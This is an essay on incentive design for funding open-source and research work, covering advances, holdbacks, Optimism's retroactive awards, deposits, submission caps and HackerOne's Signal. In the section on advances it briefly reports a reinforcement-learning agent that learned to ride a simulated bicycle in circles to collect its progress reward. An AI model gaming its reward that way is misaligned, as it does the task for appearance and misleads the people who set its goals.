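Some documents are worth paying for, such as a design that several people will build from, but it also matters who writes them. According to NLnet's *Guide for Applicants*, NLnet may order an independent security audit for projects above €50,000 and make part of the grant depend on the result. The developers then have to deal with the problems the auditor found, and can't earn that part of the grant by writing their own reassuring report.

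### Advances that cancel out

Milestone payments still arrive after the work, and some contributors need money sooner. But contributors who are paid early may take the advance and stop. Researchers have studied a very similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They often add small rewards for progress because the final goal is too far away for the program to find by chance.

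Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start, collecting the reward on every lap. A contributor who is paid for starting repairs and keeps abandoning them to start new ones is doing much the same thing.

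Ng and colleagues proved that one kind of interim reward never causes this. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can represent how much progress has been made. Whenever the program moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the additions come to

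[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels out, as do all the intermediate potentials when there are more steps. If every possible ending has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This is the same whatever the program does, so the additions can't change which plan is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any interim reward without this form makes a wrong plan look best in at least one task.

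In the calendar project, suppose the potential is $20 from when maintainers accept a repair until the work ends for any reason, and zero otherwise. We ignore the delay for now, so γ = 1. The contributor gets $20 on acceptance. On completion, the project deducts that $20 from the total reward of $120 and pays the remaining $100. If the contributor drops the work, the project takes the $20 back.

| | No advance | $20 advance, recovered from quitters | $20 advance, kept by quitters |
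|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the repair | $120 | $20 + $100 = $120 | $20 + $100 = $120 |
| Quits after acceptance | $0 | $20 − $20 = $0 | $20 |

If the advance must be returned when the work isn't finished, both contributors end up where they would have been without it. Suppose finishing an accepted repair takes another $10 worth of effort and succeeds five times in six. Finishing then leaves the contributor better off by 5/6 × $120 − $10, or $90, on average, whether the advance is $20 or $100. If quitters can keep the advance, the average gain from finishing is only 5/6 × ($120 − advance) − $10. That is about $73 with a $20 advance, and it becomes negative when the advance is above $108, so the contributor does better to quit.

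Delay changes the sums slightly. Someone who values $120 next year as much as $100 today would regard a $20 deduction next year as costing about $17 now. To leave incentives unchanged, the project would have to advance $17 and deduct $20, in effect charging interest. An organiser trying to help people who are short of money would probably waive the interest.

A recoverable advance is a loan. It helps contributors who need money before the work is finished, but it doesn't protect those who can't afford to repay it if the work fails. If the repair never ships because the maintainer goes on leave, the contributor still has to return the $20. The organiser can forgive the debt in such cases, but then it has paid for acceptance, and it will need some way to tell contributors who were unlucky from those who lost interest.

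### When people keep the advance

The theorem holds only if every ending has a potential of zero. That condition fails when a volunteer stops answering messages and keeps the $20. Chasing an anonymous account in another country would cost more than $20, so the project once again rewards people for starting.

Suppose a contributor can write the first part of a repair with $5 worth of effort, and maintainers accept half of these partial repairs. Without an advance, a contributor who never finishes a repair loses $5 on each attempt. If maintainers pay a $20 advance on acceptance and never recover it, the same contributor makes an average profit of $5 per attempt and has an incentive to start another.

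An advance is much easier to recover when the parties know each other and expect to do more business. NLnet sometimes advances money for hardware and other purchases, and its *Policy for compensation of external spending* (2022) treats this as a preliminary payment that the recipient may have to return if planned tasks are abandoned. By then, NLnet knows the recipients' real names and has a signed agreement with them. Many can also still claim payment for later milestones, which they would lose by disappearing.

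Google tried giving money in advance without such a condition. From January 2020, it offered open-source projects $5,000 or $30,000 for security work, partly because small projects might lack the resources to do the work first (Google, *Announcing updates to our patch rewards*, 2019). Anyone could nominate a project, and a panel chose among them each month, favouring software that had many users or was important to the internet. Google expected improvements in return but asked for little more than a short account of them. In December 2024, it ended the subsidies and invited developers to submit completed patches to Patch Rewards instead (Google, *Open Source Security Subsidies Rules*). Google gave no reason, so the closure isn't evidence that recipients wasted the money, but small projects that can't afford to do the work first are now worse off.

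### How much to pay early

If an organiser can't recover an advance, it has to keep it small enough that collecting advances isn't a living. Write R for the total reward and a for the part paid on acceptance. Let p_A be the chance that a low-effort proposal is accepted, p_C the chance that it is completed, and c_L its cost. Such proposals stay unprofitable as long as

p_A·a + p_C(R − a) < c_L.

In the earlier example, maintainers accepted one in 50 low-effort drafts, and one in 500 reached users. With a total reward of $120, the limits are as follows.

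| Cost of a low-effort draft | Largest safe advance |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | About $42 |
| $0.50 | About $14 |
| $0.25 | About 50 cents |
| Less than $0.24 | None, because even completion pay attracts such drafts |

A careful contributor who spends $50 and has a 60% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of completion makes an average profit of $10 without an advance and $12 with a $20 advance. The advance adds only $2 on average, but it arrives sooner and is more certain than payment on completion.

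The table covers only careless drafts. The $5 openings are better work and maintainers accept them far more often, so they become profitable once the advance exceeds $10. The organiser has to keep the advance below the lowest limit, and for many contributors an advance of $10 out of $120 will be too little to make a difference.

A project can pay more at the start if the first stage is useful on its own. The calendar project could offer $30 for a test that reproduces the fault every time, and $90 when a fix for it reaches users. If the contributor leaves after the first payment, the maintainers keep the test and someone else can use it to write the fix. Software can run each submitted test against the current program and reject any that pass, though a maintainer still has to check that the others fail for the right reason.

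## Waiting to see whether the work lasts

A repair can pass its tests, reach users and still break the calendar when the clocks next change. If the project has paid the whole reward by then, it can only ask for the money back. It could instead keep part of the reward as a *holdback* and pay it out if the repair is still working some months later. Contributors to Google's Patch Rewards wait a month, and Hacktoberfest had a review window of one or two weeks. *Retroactive funding* goes much further: the organiser decides every payment after people have had time to use the finished work.

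### How long to wait

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out when to pay someone whose work can be judged only gradually. In its model, the worker decides at the start whether to take care, and the payer can't see this choice. Evidence arrives later, such as a failure or a long period without one. The payer can promise money for any future date and will keep the promise, but can't fine the worker. The worker is less patient than the payer, so delaying a payment reduces its value to the worker by more than it reduces the cost to the payer.

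If the worker doesn't mind risk, the payer should reward only the sequence of events that is the strongest evidence of careful work, and the payer never needs more than two payment dates. In one example from the 2019 version of *Only Time Will Tell*, that sequence is one with no failures, which is what a holdback rewards.

Suppose maintainers accept both careful and careless changes to the calendar because they can't tell them apart. After acceptance, careful changes fail at a rate of 2% a month and careless ones at 20%, and contributors discount future money at 3% a month. If all three rates apply continuously, a $100 holdback paid after t months if the change hasn't failed is worth $100e^(−0.05t) today to a careful contributor and $100e^(−0.23t) to a careless one. With a six-month wait, it is worth about $74 to the careful contributor and $25 to the careless one. With a twelve-month wait,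 it is worth about $55 and $6.

Suppose also that a careful change takes $40 worth of effort and a careless one $5. To make care worthwhile, the holdback has to be worth at least $35 more to a careful contributor than to a careless one. The last two columns of the table give the smallest holdback that meets this condition and what a patient project would pay out on average for a careful change.

| Wait | $100 is worth, if careful | $100 is worth, if careless | Smallest holdback | Average payment |
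|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $95 | $79 | $223 | $219 |
| 6 months | $74 | $25 | $72 | $63 |
| 10.8 months | $58 | $8 | $70 | $56 |
| 12 months | $55 | $6 | $72 | $57 |
| 24 months | $30 | 40 cents | $118 | $73 |

A one-month wait is too short here because 82% of poor changes still work at the end of it. Fewer than one in ten would have failed within two weeks, the longest Hacktoberfest window. After two years hardly any poor changes still work, but the project has to offer a much larger reward to make up for the wait.

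Hoffmann and colleagues measure what the payer has learned by time t as I(t), which in this example is

I(t) = 1 − e^(−0.2t)/e^(−0.02t) = 1 − e^(−0.18t).

It starts at zero and approaches 1 as survival becomes near-certain proof of care. If the worker would accept the job anyway, the best date is the one that maximises e^(−Δr·t)·I(t), where Δr is how much faster the worker discounts money than the payer does. At that date, I(t) is growing at exactly the rate Δr. With Δr = 3% a month, this gives

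0.18/(e^(0.18t) − 1) = 0.03,

so e^(0.18t) = 7 and t is about 10.8 months. The project doesn't need to be this precise, since paying after six months would cost it only about $7 more per change.

The best wait is shorter for people who have good alternatives. Suppose careful contributors could make a $20 profit elsewhere, so the holdback has to be worth $60 to them. The project's best option is then to pay $77 after just under five months, at an average cost of $69. Paying some of the money at once and keeping the longer wait for the rest would cost more, about $76.

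Two payment dates can be better than one when evidence about the quality of the work comes in bursts. For example, a time-zone fix may show few signs of whether it works until the weekend the clocks change, when many appear at once. An early payment gives the contributor enough reason to take the job, and a second payment after that weekend gives them a reason to do it well. Contributors who dislike risk would want the money spread over still more dates.

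Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the theory predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a finding that executives wait longer for their pay in firms that do more research and have more room to grow, where the results of a decision presumably take longer to appear. But such firms differ from others in many ways, and companies also use pay to keep executives from leaving, not only to encourage good decisions.

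Survival is also an imperfect measure of a code change's quality. Maintainers may remove a good repair because they redesigned that part of the calendar, while a bad one can survive for years in a feature nobody uses. A contributor with $100 at stake has a reason to argue against removing a faulty change, or to keep quiet about a fault until the payment arrives. The project can prevent some of these disputes by deciding in advance which failures cancel the holdback.

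### Who leaves when the wait is long

Waiting drives away people who need the money soon, however good their work is. Suppose a careful contributor discounts future money at 10% a month, perhaps because they have an expensive debt. A $100 holdback is worth $49 to them if it comes after six months and $24 after twelve. Their change takes $40 worth of effort, so they would accept a six-month wait but not a twelve-month one. A careless contributor with savings can still expect $6 after a year for $5 worth of effort, so they have no reason to leave.

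If most of the project's contributors were this short of money, the best wait would be under six months instead of nearly eleven. Cautious contributors would still suffer, because even careful changes can fail, so they would be gambling on a delayed payment that depends on their work lasting. Milestone payments can cover living costs, so that less of the money is held back until the end.

Long waits also deter people who doubt that the organiser will pay. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the payer always keeps promises, but researchers for the Internet Bug Bounty could not count on that.

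### Optimism's awards for past work

The largest experiment in paying for work after it was done came from Optimism, which runs a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. Programmers had built free software that everyone on Ethereum relied on, but few of them had earned anything from it.

In July 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and the Optimism team designed a way to fund work after it had proved useful. Buterin argued in *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". People would still disagree about what had been useful, but an ordinary vote could settle the question reasonably well. Start-up companies attract investment because their owners may one day sell them for a lot of money. If judges reliably paid for useful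 free software, its developers could hope for a similar reward, and investors might support them in the meantime. Buterin suggested starting with 20 to 50 hand-picked judges who knew the technology.

The first round, in October 2021, paid $1 million to 58 projects. Twenty-two judges, whom Optimism called badgeholders, chose them from 106 nominations. Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) called the round a success. It said the winners seemed somewhat better than those of a comparable scheme in which the general public chose and promising new work was also funded. Buterin admitted that this was subjective and that the difference could be due to the judges' expertise rather than hindsight.

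By the third round, the awards had grown to 30 million of Optimism's OP tokens, worth about $90 million when distributed, according to Gitcoin's *Optimism RetroPGF 3* (2024). *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at over $100 million.

Optimism's retroactive awards attracted low-effort proposals even though they were for finished work. Cuesta Cañada (2024), in *RetroPGF 3*, reports that reviewers excluded 967 of the 1,594 applicants to the third round for spam or other breaches of the rules. They had excluded two in the previous round. Optimism had recently given away tokens, which probably attracted people who habitually collect such giveaways. An application for a retroactive award is still a proposal, and describing finished work takes far less effort than doing it. One judge complained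 that spammers risked nothing by applying.

About 145 judges had more than 600 applications left to review. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken a judge over 100 hours, so the judges chose which to look at. Optimism let them publish lists of recommended awards. In the *RetroPGF Round 3 Feedback Thread*, a first-time judge feared that a few people had studied the projects in depth and most of the others had relied on their lists.

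A project needed votes from at least 17 judges to receive anything. Many applicants who feared missing this quorum wrote to judges. In a small, unrepresentative poll, judges reported receiving more than 15 private messages each, and several participants compared the round to a popularity or advertising contest. Applicants also picked their own statistics, which were often flattering and hard to compare. One project listed the income it had already received but left out OP it was due to receive after a year.

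### Turning votes into money

Optimism changed its voting rule several times, partly to stop judges from manipulating the results. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which the Optimism Foundation partly paid for, found ways to exploit the rules used in the first four rounds.

In the first round, each project's score was the sum of the square roots of the votes it received from each judge. This *quadratic voting* is meant to discourage judges from putting all their votes on one favourite. But two judges with different favourites can gain by trading votes. If each has 100 votes and gives them all to their own favourite, each project gets √100 = 10 points from them. If both judges split their votes evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1 points, which is 41% more.

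The second round added up the votes, so one judge could shift a lot of money with an extreme vote. The third used the median of the votes for each project, ignoring judges who gave it none. If five judges gave a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 votes, its median would be 30. Two opponents could reduce that to 20 by giving it one vote each, although their votes would also count toward the quorum and could help the project qualify.

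Briman and colleagues call a rule *strategyproof* if a judge can never get a better result by voting dishonestly. None of the rules from the first four rounds qualified. They recommend a more complex median rule that is strategyproof, provided each judge only wants the final division of the money to be as close as possible to their own preferred division. This rule would remove the reward for trading votes or casting tiny ones, but an honest judge who had never used a project would still have to guess its value.

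Medians are harder to manipulate than averages, but they also make the awards more equal. In the third round, a recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP and the median recipient about 45,000. Seven median projects would have earned more than one project in the top 1%. This gives people a reason to split their work, as a flat payment per pull request does, and little reason to spend years on something exceptional.

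Optimism then began to rely more on metrics. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, says that metrics in the fourth round gave judges less to do but introduced selection bias. In 2025 judges stopped voting on individual projects and instead chose between formulas for rewarding them. cerv1.eth explains in *Retro Funding S7* that one set of awards was for projects that brought activity and deposits to Optimism's networks and helped those networks work together.

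| Awards | How Optimism divided the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Sum of the square roots of the votes | Judges could gain by trading votes |
| Round 2 | Total votes | One extreme vote could move a lot of money |
| Round 3 | Median of the votes cast, with a quorum | Tiny votes could lower a rival's award, and applicants lobbied judges |
| Round 4 | Median, with limits on large and small awards, guided by metrics | Selection bias in what the metrics covered |
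| 2025 | Formulas chosen by vote | Projects could earn more by raising whatever the formula counted |

A formula can't be lobbied and treats every project alike, but it still relies on a proxy. Users can move deposits around or make pointless transactions to raise a project's numbers, much as people published empty packages to earn tea rewards. Waiting until the end of the season helps only if inflated numbers tend to fall before then.

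### The pause

On January 8, 2026, Optimism announced that it would make no retroactive awards for at least twelve months. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) explains that the organisation wanted to focus on business customers and its core software, and had found coordinating many separate teams inefficient. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) adds that its leaders planned to propose other uses for the tokens reserved for the awards.

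By August 2026 Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP to retroactive awards, 9.5% of what it had set aside for them. The other 777.6 million remained unspent, and Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) forecast that none would be paid out before May 2027. In June Optimism had indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, the assembly that judges the awards, according to its *Governance Update #12*.

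Optimism said it wanted time to evaluate the awards, and its business strategy had changed, so the pause doesn't prove that the awards failed to encourage useful work. But it exposes a risk in the original idea, because someone who started a two-year project in 2024 because of the earlier awards would finish it with nobody to apply to. In January one applicant wrote in *Season 9 Governance Fund Missions* (2026) that they had been trying to get an answer since November and their project was still marked as enrolled. Another participant told the applicant that the awards had been closed for six months.

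A holdback is money owed to a particular person on a set date if a condition is met. A programme can much more easily disappoint people who only have a general hope of future awards, and those who have seen one programme stop will reasonably expect less from the next.

### Investors who pay first

In his review of the first round, Buterin imagined a 20-year-old programmer deciding between a $100,000 salary and unpaid work on free software. The programmer has a 50% chance of a retroactive award and a 30% chance of succeeding some other way, such as by getting a better job. If the two are independent, the programmer has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If judges give awards only to people who haven't otherwise succeeded, that chance falls to 20%. But the judges would have to investigate everyone's finances, and applicants would have a reason to hide their money.

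Buterin pointed out that somebody with small stakes in many projects wouldn't care which rule the judges used, because good and bad luck would average out, so that person could take over the programmer's risk. With a *certificate of impact*, a project sells investors the right to its future awards. The investors pay at the start, and if the project does well, a charity or other funder buys the certificate from them. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares this to venture capital for start-ups.

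Suppose a programmer needs $6,000 to live on while rewriting the calendar's time-zone code, and the rewrite has a 25% chance of working. A foundation is expected to pay $36,000 for a rewrite that works. The certificate is worth $9,000 on average, so an investor who buys it for $6,000 can expect to make $3,000. The programmer gets paid straight away and keeps the $6,000 even if the rewrite fails.

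The foundation pays a high price for certificates. If it had made $6,000 grants to equally good projects, it would have spent only $24,000 for each success. Certificates save it money only if investors choose projects better than it does. If only one in eight of its own grants succeeded, for example, each success would cost it $48,000. A team setting up such a market argued that investors from many backgrounds would know of small projects that no foundation had heard of. It also argued that a funder who expects one project in ten to succeed would have only a tenth as many to assess.

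Certificates also bring back the problem of paying on proposals. A programmer who sells the whole certificate is paid in advance and earns nothing more by doing the work well. The investor has to judge whether the proposal is good and whether the programmer is working on it. Investors risk their own money, so they should be more careful than an organiser who counts pull requests, but they would be wise to insist that the programmer keep a share of the certificate.

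Buterin's 2021 design included a version of this in which projects issued tokens that investors could trade. The judges would reward a project by offering to buy all its tokens at a set minimum price. A $10,000 award to a project with 1,000 tokens would set the minimum at $10 per token, and the judges could raise it later if the project proved more useful than they had thought.

Practical experience with certificates is limited. An organiser quoted by Astral Codex Ten rated one round 6 out of 10, saying it had gone fine but was not a resounding success. The organiser wanted to let more people invest and to evaluate projects more often, which would also have shortened investors' wait.

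### Projects that might do harm

A certificate can't be worth less than nothing. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) argues that investors will therefore treat a disaster like a harmless failure and may finance projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

Suppose someone plans to release a tool that reorganises people's old appointments. It has a 60% chance of working, which would be worth $10,000 to users, and a 40% chance of deleting their calendars, which would do $30,000 of damage. On average it does $6,000 more harm than good. But if a funder will pay $5,000 for a tool that works, a certificate that entitles its holder to that award is worth $3,000. Anyone who can build the tool for $1,000 therefore has a reason to try. Investors who foresee the danger can't profit by betting against the certificate, because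 its price depends on the award and not on the damage.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that it would be enough for funders to reward only projects that were a good idea when they began. A funder who has just seen a gamble succeed will tend to underestimate how dangerous it was, and many funders will prefer the simpler rule of paying for results they like. Because the most generous buyer sets the price, one careless funder can undo the caution of all the others. They were most worried about fields where accidents could be very serious, and gave dangerous experiments in machine learning and virology as examples. Their objection also applies to people who set up these markets, and they wanted funders to pay those people only in advance.

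Readers of the post suggested making participants pay for harm. One proposed having them put up money that a funder could destroy if the project turned out badly. Others preferred compulsory insurance. A fair premium for the calendar tool would be 40% of $30,000, or $12,000, far more than the $3,000 its backers could hope to earn, so nobody would build it. Insurers would estimate the risk beforehand, and a trusted panel would only have to judge the damage afterwards. But projects would have to buy insurance at the start, when few expect to sell a certificate. A rival market could also attract traders by not requiring insurance, although charities and careful funders might refuse to buy there.

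The team setting up the market replied that prizes and ordinary investment already have the same flaw, and that anyone with money and a following can reward past work even without a formal market. Both points are true, but a market that brings in more investors could still make the problem worse. The team also planned to reward only work that had looked beneficial and safe in advance, the remedy Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had thought too weak.

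How much the objection matters depends on who can stop a bad project. The calendar's maintainers can refuse a reckless change before any user installs it, so a holdback paid months later gives its author little opportunity to put users' appointments at risk. Someone who releases a separate tool or runs an experiment doesn't need the maintainers' permission, so the objection matters more in those cases.

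### What stays hidden afterwards

Some benefits stay invisible, such as the attacks that a security improvement prevents. A holdback gives a judge time to check that the improvement is still in place, but to reward its value, the judge has to estimate what would have happened without it, and waiting doesn't make that easier. dwddao and colleagues conclude from Optimism's rounds that even afterwards it is hard to say how much good a project did, or what caused it.

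Credit is just as difficult to divide. Buterin expected that members of a project might submit rival accounts of who had done what, leaving the judges to choose between them. In Optimism's third round, the largest award, 660,000 OP, went to a group of over 100 full-time contributors to Ethereum, or about 6,000 OP each. The 112 people who applied as individuals received about 15,000 OP each. Voters seem to have made little allowance for how many people each application represented, though some of the individuals may have deserved the larger amount. Waiting can make credit harder to divide, because memories fade and people leave.

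Judges can also mistake fame for usefulness. Buterin thought it natural for retroactive awards to go to better-known projects, since they had already had time to prove themselves. But judges can overlook a useful project, as his example of ethereum.cn shows. The website provided technical articles in Chinese, and judging it required reading Chinese, knowing its audience and understanding the technology. Almost none of the 22 judges could do all three. Adding five judges from China would have helped, but the others would still have outvoted them.

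Even well-known projects weren't necessarily the ones Optimism most wanted. Open Source Observer, which analyses open-source funding, found that less than 20% of the third round's money went to projects that directly contributed to the network's fees, its main source of income. The judges may have valued software that served all of Ethereum, while Optimism wanted more activity on its own network. Although the judges had two years of evidence by then, there was no agreement on what the awards were for.

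## Deposits, submission limits and track records

Delaying payment changes what a contributor can earn, but someone still has to read every proposal. The people who sent Optimism spam applications, for example, risked nothing by applying. An organiser can leave the reward as it is and make anyone who submits a bad proposal lose money, one of a limited number of submissions, or part of a good reputation.

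### What a small deposit does

A *deposit* is money that a contributor puts down with a proposal and loses if maintainers reject it. In the calendar project, once AI tools had cut the cost of a low-effort draft to $1, the $100 paid on acceptance attracted both careful and low-effort work. A low-effort draft had a 2% chance of acceptance, so it made its author $1 on average. A $5 deposit, lost 98% of the time, would turn that profit into an average loss of $3.90. A careful contributor would lose the deposit 40% of the time, so their average profit would drop only from $20 to $18.

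In general, a proposal that costs c to prepare and has a probability p of acceptance earns its author, on average,

pR − (1 − p)D − c,

where R is the reward and D the deposit. Low-effort drafts stop paying when D is more than (p_L·R − c_L)/(1 − p_L). Here that is ($2 − $1)/0.98, or about $1.02. Careful contributors still make a profit as long as D is below ($60 − $40)/0.4, or $50, so the project doesn't have to choose the sum with much precision.

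Completion pay stopped keeping out low-effort work once a draft cost less than 20 cents. A deposit would still work if drafts were free, because it charges people for being wrong however little they spent on the draft. The smallest deposit that works would in that case rise only to $2.04.

Most of the benefit comes from drafts that people decide not to send. If someone sends one anyway, the project keeps $4.90 on average, which doesn't cover the $15 of maintainer time needed to review it.

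Deposits cost newcomers more than experienced contributors because maintainers reject newcomers' proposals more often. A newcomer with a 0.2 chance of acceptance needs a $200 reward to break even without a deposit and $220 with one. For the experienced contributor, the break-even reward rises from $67 to $70.

A deposit also gives the organiser a motive to reject good work, since rejecting a sound repair saves $100 and brings in $5. The project could reduce both problems by keeping the deposit only when a proposal is plainly careless. Suppose maintainers keep the deposit for nine in ten of the low-effort drafts they reject, but for only one in twenty of the careful proposals they reject. A $5 deposit then costs the low-effort contributor $4.41 on average and the careful one $0.10.

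### Why curl doesn't charge

People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge researchers a small sum for each security report, but Daniel Stenberg has resisted. Taking money from people in many countries is complicated, and refunds and disputed payments would make more work for the maintainers. A charge would also keep out some people who had found real flaws.

He hasn't ruled it out, though. In an August 2025 mailing-list message (curl, 2025), he listed a contract or deposit as a third step to consider if moving reports to GitHub and then dropping the bounty didn't help enough.

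A reader of Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each real flaw, which the reader thought might be a "cash cow". At curl's 2025 rate of about one real flaw in twenty reports, the project would collect $200 and pay out $20 for every twenty reports, leaving $180 for at least 30 hours of reviewing, or at most $6 an hour. Few researchers would spend days on a real flaw for a net $10, so the money would come mostly from the reports that curl wants to be rid of.

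Deposits are more common where a vote takes place anyway. A candidate for the British House of Commons puts down £500 and gets it back by winning more than 5% of the vote. The Cosmos Hub, a blockchain network, takes a deposit in its own tokens with each proposal to its token holders. It destroys the deposit if more than a third of the votes are vetoes, but returns it if the proposal simply loses. The votes determine who forfeits the money, so neither system needs a paid reviewer to decide, and no bank can reverse a token payment.

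### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

Submission limits ration reviewers' attention without anyone handling money. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that maintainers could limit how many pull requests a person without write access (permission to change the code directly) may have open in a repository at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to close a pull request, or get it merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub extended the setting so that an organisation can apply one limit to all its repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

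A submission limit can make careful work pay better than a large number of drafts. Without a limit, a contributor to the calendar project could earn $40 from forty $1 drafts, compared with $20 from one careful repair. If the project accepts only five pull requests at a time, five drafts earn $5 and the repair pays more. However, someone who never meant to do careful work can still submit the five drafts and earn $5 without risking anything.

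That person may soon be able to submit again. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers closed unmerged slop pull requests after a median of about six and a half hours, so even someone limited to one open pull request at a time could submit three or four a day. Contributors can also close their own pull requests to make room for new ones.

Most people who send slop send only one pull request, so limiting each account in that study to one pull request across all projects would still have let through 60% of them.

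GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers who like the limits but gives no figures for how much low-effort work they stopped. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, said the feature had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid said it let Homebrew keep accepting outside work at a level its maintainers could handle. GitHub presumably chose satisfied users, but maintainers' willingness to review pull requests is a benefit that a count of pull requests wouldn't show. GitHub also concedes that a limit in one repository doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of others.

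### Two papers a month

A much larger experiment began on October 1, 2026, when arXiv started limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. arXiv is a free archive where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal to review them. They earn no money by posting there, but a long list of papers can help their careers.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap. People used to be able to write papers only so fast, and arXiv's volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who went well above that practical limit. AI tools have made it hard to tell where the limit is. Monthly submissions almost doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

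Submissions to the preprint server rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, slightly above the average monthly increase of just under 3% over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to show what would have happened without the cap, but there is no sign yet of a slowdown.

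The science blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out a way around the cap on the second day. The limit of two papers a month applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so ten colleagues who take turns can submit twenty papers a month. The cap also doesn't limit growth that comes from more people submitting one paper each.

Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, as Avasthi (2026) complains. The limit therefore works a little like a deposit, because an author who sends in a weak paper gives up one of the month's two submissions. Avasthi's larger objection is that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. The cap applies equally to a productive laboratory and a person generating papers in bulk, so both have to leave some work unsubmitted.

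A cap per account does much less where anyone can open an account under an invented name, because these accounts, unlike co-authors, need not be real people. Suppose the calendar project allows each account two pull requests a month. A low-effort draft still makes $1 on average, so a new account is worth $2 to someone who has used up their last one. The cap deters them only if opening an account costs more than $2.

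Brockmeier reports that Stenberg had the same trouble with bans, because a banned user could return the next day under another name. A cap still slows down a script. The 150,000 tea packages came from a dozen or so accounts, and the cap would have required 75,000. Deposits avoid this problem because each proposal needs its own deposit, whatever name its author uses.

### HackerOne's Signal score

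An organiser can also give preference to people whose earlier work was good. HackerOne scores researchers by *Signal*, which its *Signal & Impact* defines as the average reputation gained or lost per report. The scale runs from −10 to 7, with spam at the bottom and resolved flaws at the top. In HackerOne's example, two researchers have each earned 141 reputation points, but one has a Signal of 4.6 and the other 2.09. Ranking them by Signal instead of total reputation favours the one who sends fewer bad reports.

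Organisations can set a minimum Signal, which is a person's average points per report over the previous 365 days, as calculated by HackerOne. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, most programmes have long used 0, while 1.0 admits only people with a demonstrable record of success. Someone whose reports were all either resolved flaws worth 7 points or spam worth −10 would need about 65% of them to be resolved flaws to average 1.0.

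People below the minimum get three trial reports to use across all the programmes that would otherwise exclude them. A confirmed report restores all three. Someone who uses them up without a confirmed report waits 90 days. Trial reports work like a deposit that costs no money, since a newcomer risks one of three chances on each report.

Node.js raised its minimum Signal score for vulnerability reports on HackerOne to 1.0 after receiving over 30 reports between December 15, 2025 and January 15, 2026. Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven a month. At first, newcomers could still submit a few reports. An update to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* ended that on February 19, requiring researchers without a score to contact the project's security team through Slack.

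The Signal requirement is a heavy burden on honest newcomers. HackerOne calculates a Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, excluding duplicates and reports it considers merely informative. A beginner who finds a real flaw in Node.js must therefore already have at least four other such reports, or get a busy volunteer's attention by private message. Node.js in effect leaves other projects to deal with beginners' mistakes, and if every programme did the same, nobody could earn a first score.

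Node.js had little room to treat newcomers more leniently. As long as accounts are free, someone with a terrible record can come back as a newcomer, so a project can't offer newcomers anything without also offering it to the people it has just excluded.

The change also makes Node.js a less useful test of the effects of bounties. Node.js stopped newcomers from reporting through HackerOne about five weeks before the fund behind its bounty stopped taking submissions, so either event could have caused a later drop in bad reports.

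A good record gives people something to lose, but it also allows them some lapses. A researcher with thirty closed reports and a Signal of 4.6 could send nine pieces of spam and still have a Signal above 1.0.

### Why researchers don't check their own reports

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, use an economic model to explain where invalid reports come from. A researcher spends time t looking for flaws and finds D(t) possible ones, of which a fraction Φ are real. The researcher can spend a further time v checking some of them, starting with the easiest, and discard those that turn out to be wrong. If each real flaw earns a bounty b and the researcher's time is worth W an hour, the researcher gains

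bΦD(t) − W(t + v).

In this formula, checking only lowers the finder's payoff, because a real flaw earns the bounty whether or not the finder checked it, and a false one carries no penalty. The finder therefore does best by checking nothing, however large the bounty. A larger bounty only makes people search longer and submit more reports, both real and false.

Suppose a researcher has found 24 possible flaws, of which six are real. With no rule against invalid reports, they send all 24. If the platform instead demands that a share α of their reports be valid, they have to check a fraction

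(α − Φ)/(α(1 − Φ))

of what they find. With Φ at one-quarter and α at one-half, this comes to two-thirds, or 16 of the 24. They discard the 12 false ones among those 16 and send the remaining 12 reports, six of them real. To reach 75% accuracy, they would have to check about 21.

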